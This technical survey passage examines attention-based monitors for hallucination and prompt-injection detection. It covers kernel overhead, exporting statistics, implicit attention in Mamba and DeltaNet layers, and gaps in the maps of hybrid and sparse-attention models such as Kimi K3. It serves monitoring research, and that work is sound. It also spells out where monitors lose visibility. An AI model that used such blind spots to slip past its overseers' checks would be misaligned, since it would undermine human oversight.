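On an Nvidia H100, computing the statistics behind Lookback Lens, LLM-Check, RAUQ, INTRYGUE and SinkProbe for every head and layer of Qwen3-8B added 16% to the time of one run over a 2,000-token input. At 35,000 tokens it added 1.4%. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it added about 170% at 2,000 tokens and about 6% at 35,000.

Most of the overhead on short inputs comes from the Python code around the kernels, which adds a fixed 47 to 60 milliseconds per run. Very little comes from attention arithmetic. In a profile of Qwen3-8B on inputs of 90 to 253 tokens, the GPU's working time rose only from 13 to 18 milliseconds. But the number of GPU programs the computer launched rose from 2,005 to 5,173, and it stopped to wait for a value from the GPU 361 times instead of once. Compiled code could remove most of this delay.

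The 1.4% figure depends on the task, because the statistics cover only the answer and so add little time when a long document gets a short answer. Volodichev and colleagues also timed a single attention layer in which 30% of the tokens belonged to the answer. At lengths of 15,000 to 100,000 tokens, the fused and lookup statistics added 3–14% to that layer's time, and the column sums raised the total increase to 32–47%. A model that writes long chains of reasoning would be closer to this case. These percentages apply only to the attention layer, and a full model also spends time on its feed-forward networks.

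The method needs little storage. For Qwen3-8B it keeps five four-byte numbers for each of 32 heads in 36 layers, which comes to 22.5 KiB per answer token, or about 22 MiB for a 1,000-token answer. On the test sample with the largest block of answer weights, which had 785 answer tokens in a text of about 7,200, the kernels added 53 milliseconds and 23 MiB. The dense method, which stores each layer's attention weights and deletes them before moving to the next layer, added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GiB. Keeping the full maps of all layers for the longest test input, 8,400 tokens, would have taken 152 GiB, more than the card's memory.

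An operator who already has a dense pipeline has little reason to replace it for short texts. On question-answering inputs with a median of about 500 tokens, processed one at a time, the dense method was slightly faster than the kernels, at 1.19 milliseconds per layer against 1.26. With eight inputs at once, the kernels were faster, at 4.71 milliseconds against 7.60, and used 136 MiB against 1.4 GiB. Whether either method is worth the time and memory depends on what attention adds to other signals. In the same study, it significantly raised F1 in six of twelve combinations of dataset and proxy model.

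### Accuracy

The kernels' statistics are more accurate than those from a stored map because the kernels sum the 32-bit weights before they are rounded to BF16. For entropy, the average error against a high-precision reference was 0.016 with a stored map and 0.0000035 with a kernel.

The gain matters most for heads that concentrate on one or two tokens. Their entropy can be below 0.25, and on 32,000-token texts the stored map was off by as much as 0.014 in such heads. The map's coarser numbers were still good enough for most purposes. Both methods ranked the heads by a given statistic in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998 against the reference. On short real inputs, the average difference between the two methods ranged from 0.04% to 1.6%, depending on the statistic. A monitor trained on eager maps should therefore keep working with kernel statistics, provided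 that the definitions match.

### Limits of the kernels

The code of Volodichev and colleagues is not ready for a production server. It processes a complete answer in one call and cannot produce statistics token by token during generation. It does not support sliding-window attention, in which each token reads only a fixed number of recent tokens. A model with such layers still runs, but they return no statistics. The kernels also accept only three head sizes, and they are slower than cuDNN even with the statistics switched off.

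Extending the fused statistics to live generation looks feasible, though someone would have to write the kernel. Decoding kernels often split a long KV cache among several processors. The processors' running totals can be merged in the same way as the denominators, by rescaling each to the larger maximum and then adding.

### Column sums in cache eviction

Some methods for saving memory already compute column sums while the model runs. When the KV cache outgrows the available memory, a server can evict tokens by deleting the keys and values that seem least useful. H2O (heavy-hitter oracle) ranks tokens by the total attention they have received so far, which is a column sum. SnapKV uses the same sum but only over a window of recent queries.

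*Learning how to Forget* (Seeger, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that few people use H2O despite its good results, mainly because no fast kernel derived from FlashAttention returned the sums of attention weights that H2O needs. The paper supplies code that computes these sums alongside FlashInfer, a library of fast attention kernels for serving. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes the same problem with methods that rank tokens by attention weights, and proposes a score that uses only the keys.

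Seeger and colleagues also divide each total by the number of tokens processed since the token entered the cache, so that old tokens have no built-in advantage. The result is almost exactly the sink score that SinkProbe uses. A server that evicts tokens by this rule would already have most of SinkProbe's input during generation. After an eviction, however, the softmax spreads its weight over the surviving tokens only, so a classifier trained on full maps would receive inflated scores.

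Eviction methods also show how to get column sums with less computation. *AhaKV* (2025) leaves the main computation to FlashAttention and scores only a few recent queries in a separate step. *RefreshKV* (2024) recomputes attention scores only at the occasional steps when the model reads its full cache. For a 1,000-token answer, a window of 32 rows would need about 3% of the scores that a full second pass computes. It is an open question whether sink scores from such a window still reveal hallucinations.

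A rescoring kernel can also take the values into account. *DropKV* (2026) recomputes weights from the stored LSE and adds up, over a window of queries, this score for each token j:

[a(i, j) / (1 − a(i, j))]² × ‖o(i) − v(j)‖²

Here o(i) is the head's output for token i, and v(j) is the value of token j. The formula gives the squared change in the output if token j were removed and the softmax redistributed its weight among the remaining tokens. In the running example, the first token has a weight of 0.237 and a value of 10, and the output is 25.81. Removing that token changes the output by 0.237 / 0.763 × (25.81 − 10), or 4.91, which matches a direct calculation of the new output, 30.72. This could matter to hallucination detection because Binkowski and colleagues found that the sinks their classifier relied on tended to have unusually large value vectors, although their sink score does not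 use values. This was only a correlation and did not hold in every layer.

### Exporting only the large weights

LEMON can already run while a model generates text, but only without the fused kernel, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues switch to eager attention for every new token. The faster version of LEMON added 2.6 milliseconds per token on Llama-2-13B. The monitor's own network took 0.3 milliseconds of that, and extracting attention and updating the graph took the rest. The researchers timed a single sample, so the overall figure of 6–8% may not hold for long contexts or a busy server.

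*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) modifies vLLM to avoid the switch. Its kernel, FlashInspect, exports every attention weight above a chosen threshold during live serving. It keeps a key as a candidate if the key's share of the denominator so far reaches the threshold. The denominator can only grow relative to any one key's contribution, so a key's share can only fall, and the kernel never misses a key whose final weight is above the threshold. Once the denominator is final, a second step removes the candidates whose shares have fallen below the threshold.

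With a threshold of 0.25, the example row yields two candidates. The first token enters with a share of 0.88 and the third with 0.644. The first token's final weight is only 0.237, so the second step deletes it, leaving the third. A row's weights sum to one, so at most four can be 0.25 or above, however long the text is.

On Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts of 16,000 tokens and answers of 2,000, the export lengthened the average time between tokens by 4.9% and cut throughput by 5.2%. Recomputing the weights separately lengthened the time by 22.7% and cut throughput by 19.9%. Blum and colleagues measured speed but not detection, so it remains unclear how well a graph-based monitor works without the small weights. Monitors that use sums would work poorly with this list, because the weight on a long document comes mostly from small contributions. In the example, they would compute a prompt mass of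 0 instead of 0.269.

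## What takes the place of the map in state-space and linear-attention layers?

A recurrent layer computes no attention weights, so a modified kernel has none to output. The layer stores its memory of the text in the recurrent state, a matrix that it updates at every token. A monitor can afterwards derive token-to-token weights, called implicit attention, from the update rule. It can also read the state and the gates that control it, which the layer computes as it runs. Large open models such as Kimi K3 now combine these layers with ordinary attention layers.

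### A memory of fixed size

The simplest recurrent layer is plain linear attention. Each token still has a query, a key and a value. The layer stores the value under the key by adding their outer product to the state, and it produces an output by multiplying the state by the query:

S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

o(t) = S(t) q(t)

The outer product v kᵀ is a table of every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. A query that matches one stored key returns that key's value, provided the other keys don't overlap with it. But the state can hold only a limited number of non-overlapping keys. In a longer text, a query for one value also picks up pieces of others, as Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues point out in *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026).

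Newer layers deal with this by forgetting. Mamba-2, a state-space layer, has almost the same rule as linear attention but first multiplies the old state by a decay gate α(t), a number between 0 and 1 that the layer calculates from the current token:

S(t) = α(t) S(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

Everything in the state fades at the same rate. DeltaNet erases more selectively. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made it practical to train. DeltaNet looks up the value the state already returns for the new key and writes only the difference between the new value and the old one. A write strength β(t) scales this correction from 0, which leaves the state unchanged, to 1, which replaces the old value completely.

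Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the decay gate with this correction:

S(t) = α(t) S(t−1) [I − β(t) k(t) k(t)ᵀ] + β(t) v(t) k(t)ᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and the bracket removes what the state held in the direction of the new key. In an example small enough to work by hand, the values are single numbers, so the state is a row of two numbers. Token 1 has key (1, 0) and value 10, and token 2 has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 20. There is no decay and the write strength is 1.

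After token 1, the state is (10, 0). For token 2's key, this state returns 10 × 0.6 = 6, which is 14 short of token 2's value of 20, so the layer adds 14 times that key to the state. The new state is (10 + 14 × 0.6, 14 × 0.8) = (18.4, 11.2), which returns 20 for token 2's key. A query of (0, 1) gives an output of 11.2.

The choice of rule affects how much a model can recall. In tests with 1.3-billion-parameter models, a Mamba-2 model found a passkey hidden in about 8,000 tokens of text 30.4% of the time, while a Gated DeltaNet model found it 91.8% of the time. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each entry of the key its own decay gate. Gated DeltaNet-2 also separates the strength of erasing from the strength of writing.

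### Mamba's step size

The original Mamba works on one channel at a time, a channel being one entry of the vector that represents a token inside the layer. Each channel has its own small state h of N numbers:

h(t) = exp(Δ(t) A) h(t−1) + Δ(t) B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t) · h(t)

Here x(t) is the channel's input and A is a set of learned negative numbers. The layer computes B(t) and C(t) from the token, and they act as a key and a query. The step size Δ(t) is Mamba's gate and controls both forgetting and writing.

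With N = 1, A = −1 and B = C = 1, a token with Δ = 0.1 keeps exp(−0.1), or about 90%, of the old state and adds a tenth of its own input. A token with Δ = 2 keeps about 14% and adds twice its input. The larger Δ is, the more the token's input replaces the old state.

### Unrolling the update into weights

All of these rules are linear in the values, so the output at token t is a weighted sum of the values of tokens 1 to t. Substituting each state into the next gives the weights. For Mamba-2, the weight of source token j is the match between key and query, reduced by every decay since:

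w(t, j) = α(j+1) × … × α(t) × k(j) · q(t)

Mamba's weights have the same structure. In the toy channel, if three tokens have step sizes of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, their weights at the third token are 0.82, 0.09 and 0.10. If the third step size were 2, the weights would be 0.12, 0.01 and 2.

For the gated delta rule, every later token also erases. Write E(i) for token i's combined decay and erase step, α(i) [I − β(i) k(i) k(i)ᵀ]. Then

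w(t, j) = β(j) × k(j)ᵀ E(j+1) … E(t) q(t)

The weight on a source token is its write strength times the dot product of its key with the query, after the query has passed backward through every later decay and erase step. In the example, token 2's erase step changes the query from (0, 1) to (0, 1) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.48, 0.36). The dot product of this with token 1's key is −0.48, which is token 1's weight. No steps follow token 2, so its weight uses the original query and is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The weighted sum of the values is −0.48 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 11.2, the output found above.

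| Layer | Decay in the example | Erases along the new key | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | no | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.5 | no | 0 | 0.8 |
| DeltaNet | none | yes | −0.48 | 0.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.5 | yes | −0.24 | 0.8 |
| KDA | 1 and 0.5 for the two key entries | yes | −0.48 | 0.8 |

Under the delta rule, token 1 gets a substantial negative weight even though the query has nothing in common with token 1's key. This happens because token 2's correction to the state depended on what token 1 had written there.

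Later tokens keep changing the weights of earlier ones. Adding a third token with key (0.8, 0.6), again with full write strength and no decay, changes the weights for the same query to −0.61, 0.22 and 0.60. Token 2 loses almost three quarters of its weight, while token 1's weight grows in magnitude. In softmax attention, an extra key would have reduced both old weights by the same factor.

### What happens to the familiar statistics

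Most of the statistics in attention-based monitors assume that a row is a set of positive shares that add up to one. If token 1 is the prompt and token 2 the answer, with weights of −0.48 and 0.80, the prompt's "share" would be −0.48 / 0.32, or −150%. Entropy requires the logarithm of each weight, which is undefined for a negative number. LLM-Check's average of the log diagonal fails for the same reason, since a diagonal cell is β(t) k(t) · q(t), which can have either sign. A column mean can still be calculated, but a high one no longer identifies a sink, because the weights in a row have no fixed total for one token to take up.

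Taking absolute values and rescaling them gives 0.375 and 0.625, which look like attention weights, but this hides cancellation. Two tokens with weights of 5 and −5 and similar value vectors together contribute almost nothing to the output, yet they would dominate the row after rescaling.

Some recurrent designs, such as RWKV, keep more of the softmax structure. RWKV divides by a running sum of exponentials, so its weights are positive and sum to one before the output gate is applied. But they depend only on the source token's key and distance, not on a query.

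A delta-rule layer has more than one implicit map. Yang, Wang and colleagues also write the DeltaNet state as a sum of corrections, each stored under its token's key. In the example, the corrections are 10 and 14, and the query gives them weights of 0 and 0.8, which again produces 11.2. Both maps reproduce the output exactly, but one gives token 1 a weight of −0.48 and the other gives it 0, because token 1's influence is included in token 2's correction. Anyone who reports implicit attention for such a layer has to specify which map they used.

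Unrolling also makes computation grow quadratically with sequence length, which recurrent layers were designed to avoid. With keys of d entries, running DeltaNet over L tokens takes on the order of L × d² operations, while computing every pairwise weight takes on the order of L² × d. If d is 128, computing the full map takes roughly 32 times as much arithmetic at 4,096 tokens and 8,000 times as much at a million.

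Sums over part of a row are an exception. Because the layer is linear in the values, a monitor could give every token one extra value entry, set to 1 for prompt tokens and 0 for the others. The matching entry of the output would be the sum of the prompt's weights. In the example, it is −0.48, the correct sum. With 128 value entries per head, this enlarges the state by less than 1%. The prompt sum of a recurrent layer is therefore easy to compute, but it is hard to know what a value of −0.48 means for the answer.

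### Tests of implicit attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, were the first to unroll Mamba in this way. They averaged the maps over each layer's channels and multiplied the averaged maps across layers to see which parts of an input influenced the output. Much of this work was on image classifiers, where the result is a heat map of the picture. They report scores on explainability metrics comparable to those of transformers of similar size.

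The number of maps is also a problem. A transformer layer has one map per head, but a Mamba layer has one per channel, and each of these is a sum of N maps, one for each number in the channel's state. Ali and colleagues estimate that Mamba produces about 100 × N times as many maps as a transformer. A 370-million-parameter Mamba has 48 layers of 2,048 channels, which makes 98,304 maps even before each is split into N. At 4,096 tokens and two bytes per weight, they would fill 3.3 TB, compared with 34 GB for the much larger Llama-2-7B. Mamba-2 has far fewer maps because all the channels in a head share a gate.

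Those maps also leave out much of the layer. Before the recurrence, Mamba blends each token with its immediate neighbours in a short convolution, and afterwards it multiplies the result by an output gate. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024) write each of these steps as a matrix and multiply the matrices to get a fuller map. The same method applies to Mamba-2, RWKV and Griffin. In their experiments on images and text, the fuller maps gave better explanations for Mamba than the earlier maps did, and the results for the other architectures were competitive with the best explanation methods for transformers.

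The convolution also makes the contributions of neighbouring tokens hard to separate, because the layer then applies a nonlinear function, SiLU, to their sum. SiLU(1) is 0.73 and SiLU(2) is 1.76, so two neighbours that each supply 1 produce more together than the 1.46 they would produce separately. Pitorro and Treviso (2025) address this in *LaTIM* by applying SiLU to each token's part separately and accepting the resulting error. LaTIM then traces each part through the rest of the layer to get a vector for each pair of tokens, which is the source token's contribution to the output. The length of that vector is the score, so scores are never negative.

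Pitorro and Treviso checked the scores against a known answer by training small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A faithful map should link each copied token to its original or a direct neighbour. For Mamba-2, the maps of Ali and colleagues identified these links with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.98 for LaTIM. For Mamba-1, the scores were closer, at 0.84 and 0.88 respectively.

They also fine-tuned Mamba models to translate German into English and compared the maps with word alignments made by people. Using each method's best layer, LaTIM had an alignment error rate of 0.44 to 0.52, depending on the model, compared with 0.84 or 0.85 for the earlier maps. Combining all layers into one map raised LaTIM's error rate to between 0.63 and 0.69, so a user would need some labelled examples to find the best layer.

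The test closest to monitoring was a retrieval task in which several keys each had a number attached. In one case the model returned 4612365 instead of 5661907. LaTIM's map showed that the model had failed to focus consistently on the right key, while the earlier method often highlighted misleading tokens. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from inspecting individual maps, and none of these studies trained a hallucination or injection detector on implicit attention.

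LaTIM's approximation also gets worse with depth. The average error per layer rose from 0.21 in the first third of a Mamba-2 model to 0.57 in the last. Removing SiLU from the model brought the error to zero and barely changed translation quality, but the change required further training, which an operator monitoring someone else's model can't do. Pitorro and Treviso expect the method to extend to DeltaNet, although they tested only Mamba models. *DeltaTrace* (October 2026) traces influence backward through Gated DeltaNet's memory, a form of attribution that doesn't need a map.

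### Gates and decay horizons

Monitoring the gates takes much less compute than monitoring implicit weights, because the layer already computes them and there are only one or two numbers per head for each token, or one per channel in Mamba-1 and KDA. The gates show how strongly the layer writes a token and how much of the past it drops at that point, but not which earlier token mattered.

Gates do put a limit on how far back a head can reach. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DASC*, define a retention horizon as the number of tokens after which decay alone has reduced a stored item to a thousandth of its strength:

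horizon = ln 0.001 / ln α

These estimates of α come from the model's weights, with one fixed input in place of the actual text. In Qwen3-Next, which uses Gated DeltaNet, the median head has an α of 0.969, which gives a horizon of about 219 tokens. The median for Kimi K3 is 0.942, or 116 tokens. For Kimi-Linear, an earlier model with KDA layers, it is 0.471, or only 9 tokens. Values vary widely around these medians, and a minority of heads and channels retain information for far longer.

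The estimates rank heads well within a layer, with a median rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.90, depending on the model, with the decay that Yu and colleagues measured on real conversations. A monitor could use horizons to choose which heads to inspect. A head with a horizon of 9 tokens can't hold an instruction from 5,000 tokens ago, so its state is useless for checking whether the model still has that instruction in memory.

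An instruction may be lost even when the horizon is long, because erasure also removes content. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *STEPQuant*, a study of storing states at lower precision. They added a single rounding error to the states of 32 Qwen heads and followed it through 7,936 more tokens. When only the gates could reduce the error, it caused about 27 times as much squared error in the outputs as when the layer's erase steps also acted on it. Although they tracked an error rather than a stored fact, the update acts on both in the same way, so horizons calculated from the gates are upper limits.

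### Reading the state itself

Unlike an attention map, the recurrent state stays in GPU memory between tokens, because the layer uses it to process the next one. A monitor can therefore copy it without changing the kernel. But the layer overwrites the state at every step, so to keep a history, a monitor has to copy each state before the next step. During prefill, it can't copy the state after every token, because the usual algorithm processes the prompt in chunks of 64 or 128 tokens and never writes out the states in between.

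The simplest summary of a state is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Another is effective rank, which compares the state's total energy with that of its strongest direction:

effective rank = (sum of squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

A state with two singular values of 3 has an effective rank of 2. If one of them shrinks to 0.3, the effective rank drops to 1.01, and the state in effect stores information along a single direction.

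Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *KDA+*, found that these two numbers can reveal a failure that doesn't show in the training loss. At a context length of 64,000 tokens, 3 of 8 pretraining runs with Gated DeltaNet-2 broke down. In one of them, the state grew until it overflowed at token 52,736, after its effective rank had fallen to nearly 1. Another run finished with a finite loss even though an entry of its state had exceeded 10³⁶. These failures occur because Gated DeltaNet-2 can look up old content in one direction and erase it in another, which may amplify the state. Gated DeltaNet and KDA can't do this, and their states shrink or stay level when nothing new is written. In those layers, an unusual norm is more likely to reflect the text than a numerical fault.

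It may not reflect anything as specific as a hallucination. *Lost in State Space* (2026) trained a probe on the raw state of a frozen Mamba to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After ten rounds of training, the probe put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class, including the 322 that belonged in the other. The states were too similar to one another for the probe to separate them. This is one small model and one task, but it shows that information can be hard to extract from a state even when that state has processed every token.

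In models that also have attention layers, the answer may not come from the state. When Yu and colleagues set the recurrent states of a cached prompt to zero in Qwen3-Next and Kimi-Linear, accuracy on a simple lookup task fell by at most one percentage point. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), linear attention in such models helps build the query and softmax attention does the lookup.

Serving software can also alter the state for reasons unrelated to the text. To save memory when many users share a prompt, the system of Yu and colleagues stores only the heads or channels with long horizons and by default fills the rest with zeros. A monitor that tracks state norms would register a sudden drop whenever the server reused such a prompt. The monitor should either ignore the units with short horizons or be notified when the server reuses a prompt.

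### The state sink in Mamba-2

Mamba has a counterpart to the attention sink, which Jiang and Zhang (June 2026) call the state sink. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, they found that the step size Δ is unusually large at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that opens a text. An attention sink arises because softmax weights have to sum to one, so any surplus weight must go to some token. Mamba has no such constraint, so the state sink must originate in the gate itself.

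Jiang and Zhang tested whether the heads with this signature do the corresponding work. Their probe uses a simple threshold to select heads whose gate activation is clearly higher than usual on the opening marker but not on the other kinds of boundary token. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, it selected about 5% of all heads. They then silenced these heads and measured the increase in the model's loss, in nats, on the first eight tokens after the marker. An increase of one nat means the model's probability for the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

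Silencing the selected heads raised the loss by 1.70 nats more than silencing random sets of the same size. With the selected heads silenced, the model also failed all 30 trials of retrieving a fact from a 1,024-token text. The intact model and a model with one random set silenced each succeeded in all 30.

But a different probe, which took the heads with the highest activation overall, found an almost entirely different set, with only 13 of 254 heads in common. Silencing this second set raised the loss by 2.40 nats. Jiang and Zhang also silenced only the heads unique to each set, and in every comparison at least one of these two groups still had an effect, so the shared heads did not account for all of it. They had predicted that at least three of four other measures of sink behaviour would largely agree with their probe, but the overlap was 0.07 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement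 and chance is about 0.05.

The gate reading identified these heads but was not the source of their effect. Removing the input-dependent part of Δ, or fixing Δ at its median, changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' outputs changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. In Mamba-1, by contrast, where each channel has its own gate, disturbing the gate had a large effect on the tokens after the opening marker. Jiang and Zhang suspect that the difference arises because Mamba-2 shares one gate across all the channels of a head, but their controls don't confirm this.

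A detector can use heads that reliably correlate with a failure, even if they don't cause it. The result matters more for choosing which heads to monitor. Someone who runs one probe and keeps only the top 5% of heads may miss others that are just as important. Jiang and Zhang recommend running a second probe of a different kind and silencing the heads on which the two disagree. They tested models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They did not test hybrids or Gated DeltaNet, whose separate write and decay gates could behave differently.

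## What does a monitor see when only some layers have attention maps?

In a hybrid model, attention maps show which positions the attention layers retrieve information from, but not how the recurrent layers between them determined what to retrieve. Kimi K3, a large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, computes softmax attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. The Qwen3.5 models have three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids have nine.

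| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Share with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 69 (KDA) | 24 | 26% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 (KDA) | 24, all sparse | 26%, with gaps |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 (Gated DeltaNet) | 8 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 (Gated DeltaNet) | 16 | 25% |
| Granite 4.0, 1B and 7B | 36 (Mamba-2) | 4 | 10% |

The remaining maps are still numerous and large. K3 has 96 heads in each of its 24 attention layers, so it produces 2,304 maps, more than twice as many as Llama-2-7B. At K3's full context of about a million tokens, the rows that a single new token adds to these maps would take 4.8 GB.

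The maps are harder to interpret than a transformer's, though. In any model, by the later layers, the hidden state at a token's position contains information from other tokens. A transformer's earlier maps show how that information got there. K3 usually has three recurrent layers between attention layers, and these move information between tokens without producing a map. A high attention weight therefore shows which position the head read, but the information at that position may have come from other tokens through the recurrent layers.

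Many of these attention layers are also gated, meaning they multiply their attention output by learned numbers between 0 and 1. A head can therefore put half its weight on a token and still pass on almost nothing. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which gating cut the share of attention on the first token from 47% to under 5%. Sinks would be much smaller in such a model, so a version of SinkProbe trained on ungated maps would probably need retraining.

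### Sparse attention leaves gaps in the remaining maps

Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps K3's 69 recurrent layers but replaces all 24 attention layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). Each token in these layers attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions. DSA first appeared in DeepSeek's models, and GLM-5 and its successors also use it. *DoSA* (2026) lists several other recent models with learned token selection, including MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

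A small network called the indexer picks the positions. It has its own heads, queries and keys, separate from those of the main attention. The report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the indexer's score for current token t and earlier token s as

I(t, s) = Σ w(t, h) × max(0, q(t, h) · k(s))

The sum is over the indexer's heads h, and the layer calculates the head weights w from the current token. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies the ordinary softmax only to those.

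Suppose an indexer with two heads, weighted 0.5 and 1, is allowed to keep two tokens from the earlier row with attention scores 2, 0, 3 and 1.

| Token | Dot products in the indexer | Index score | Weight with full attention | Weight with sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 2.0 | 0.237 | 0.269 |
| 2 | −1 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.032 | never computed |
| 3 | 4 and 1 | 3.0 | 0.644 | 0.731 |
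| 4 | 1 and −1 | 0.5 | 0.087 | never computed |

The two remaining weights grow by the same factor, 1.135, because they must now sum to one. The row's entropy falls from 0.95 to 0.58 although the head's queries and keys haven't changed. A monitor trained on full maps could therefore wrongly classify the head as more focused. A bad selection distorts the row more. If the indexer had kept tokens 3 and 4, the weight on the prompt (tokens 1 and 2) would have been 0 instead of 0.269.

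For texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the indexer keeps every token and the map is complete. The last row is missing about 98.4% of its weights at 128,000 tokens and 99.8% at a million. No kernel could save these weights, because the model never computes them. The cache still holds the keys, so a monitor can calculate what the weights would have been under full attention, but the calculated weights had no effect on the answer.

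Short rows make the real attention weights easier to store. With 96 heads, a new row in one layer takes at most 0.39 MB, while a full row at a million tokens takes 201 MB. A monitor could keep every attention weight that K3.1 Pro used in a 1,000-token answer in about 9.4 GB, if the kernel wrote them out.

### Could the indexer's scores serve as a signal?

The indexer scores every earlier token, including the ones it rejects, and DeepSeek trained it to imitate attention. In a warm-up stage of 2.1 billion tokens, DeepSeek froze the main model, which still used full attention. The indexer was trained so that its scores, after a softmax, matched the main model's attention weights, summed across all heads and rescaled to total one. DeepSeek then switched on token selection and trained both the indexer and the main model for another 943.7 billion tokens.

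The indexer's selection matches full attention less closely as the text gets longer. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention weight on the indexer's 2,048 tokens with the weight on each head's 2,048 most-attended tokens. In DeepSeek-V3.2, the indexer captured 99.3% of that maximum at 4,000 tokens but only 90.0% at 128,000. In GLM-5, the figure fell from 99.5% to 94.3%. These are averages over heads, so the selection could still be poor for a few of them.

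Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, compared the indexer's scores with the full attention weights on a prompt of about 6,000 tokens, where one of 78 near-identical lines held the answer. The scores closely followed the weights. At one layer, the indexer selected 58% of the tokens in the right line, compared with an average of 22% per line. Across the four layers examined, the selected tokens held 95–98% of the full attention weight, even though only 56–66% of them were among the 2,048 tokens that full attention weighted most. This was one prompt, and 2,048 tokens is about a third of it, so good coverage was easier than it would be in a long document.

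A monitor could use these scores to estimate how much a layer as a whole draws on a document or an instruction. They are less suitable for methods that rely on a few selected heads, such as Attention Tracker, because the indexer learned to match a sum over all heads. The second training stage also compared the indexer with attention only on the selected tokens, so that stage did not train the scores of rejected tokens to stay in proportion to the attention they would have received. The scores are also not shares of attention, and they can be negative because the head weights can be, so a monitor would have to convert them before adding them up.

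Software may not compute all of the scores. *IndexCache* (2026) lets several layers share one selection, and the layers that reuse it compute no scores. Wang and colleagues found that this sharing lowered the captured weight in DeepSeek-V3.2 from 90.0% to 85.1% at 128,000 tokens. The LongCat models share selections between pairs of layers. They can also search in two steps, first choosing promising pages of text and then scoring only the tokens inside them. *AttentionIndex* (2026) also speeds up the search by approximating the full selection.

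The list of selected positions is easier to obtain than the scores, because the indexer has to output it before the attention step can start (*Multi-layer Indexer*, 2026). At four bytes per position, the list takes 8 KB per token and layer. A monitor could count how many selected tokens lie in the user's instruction. But a token with a weight of 0.5 would count the same as one with almost none, and in the model that Zan and colleagues studied, the first 16 and last 1,024 tokens were always on the list. None of these papers tried to detect hallucinations or prompt injections from an indexer, so its value to a monitor is still unknown.

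### What decides the lookup

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (November 2026) tested what the recurrent layers contribute when a hybrid model finds a fact in its prompt. Each prompt contained a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. The start of the answer was already written, so the model only had to produce the value as its next token. The researchers tested 100 prompts in each of three formats on Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters and Granite 4.0 models with 1 and 7 billion. All four models answered at least 99% of the prompts correctly in the main format.

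To find where the lookup happens, they cut off the 9-billion-parameter Qwen after different layers and sent the hidden state straight to the output step. Accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19 (counting from zero), an attention layer, and then jumped to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the full model. They call this layer the reader.

Next they removed the recurrent layers in blocks of three by setting their outputs to zero, leaving the feed-forward networks and attention layers in place. Removing the first block reduced accuracy on the task to 0.01. Replacing that block with a linear function applied to each token separately restored accuracy to 1.00, so the block's only contribution to the lookup was to put each token's identity into a usable form.

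Removing the block just before the reader left accuracy at 1.00, but the reader's attention to the correct dictionary entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The gap between the model's raw output scores for the right value and a wrong one also halved, from 23.8 to 11.6. Later attention layers found the answer instead, so a monitor watching only the reader would have raised false alarms on correct answers.

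This backup varies between models. Removing the corresponding block cut accuracy to 0.13 in the smallest Qwen and to 0.00 in the smaller Granite, so the same drop in attention would have been a good warning in those models.

### Changing the question without changing the text

The transplant test used two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. The researchers recorded the output of one recurrent block at the last token of prompt A and inserted it at the same place while the model processed prompt B. When they transplanted the output of the block before the reader, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen answered A's question instead of B's in 97–99% of cases, depending on the format. Transplanting the output of any other block had no effect. The reader's attention also shifted, with an average weight of 0.78 on the entry that A's question was about.

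In that test, the map accurately showed what the model looked up. Most of the weight was on one entry, as in a successful lookup, so a monitor would have to compare that entry with the question to find that it was wrong. The map did not show that a recurrent layer had caused the change.

The researchers then tested the reader's query and keys separately. When they recomputed the reader's attention with the query from a run without the block, it favoured the right entry in only about half the prompts. With the keys from that run and the normal query, it favoured the right entry every time. The block therefore acts mainly on the query.

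The block's recurrent state already contains the target of the lookup before the last token arrives. Copying the state from prompt A just before that token redirected 99% of the answers, while copying A's input to the block at the last token redirected none. Yu and colleagues had earlier found that erasing the recurrent states of a cached prompt hardly affected a simple lookup. The two findings may be compatible, because if the question comes after the cached part, the recurrent layers can still get its target from the new tokens, while the KV cache supplies the dictionary.

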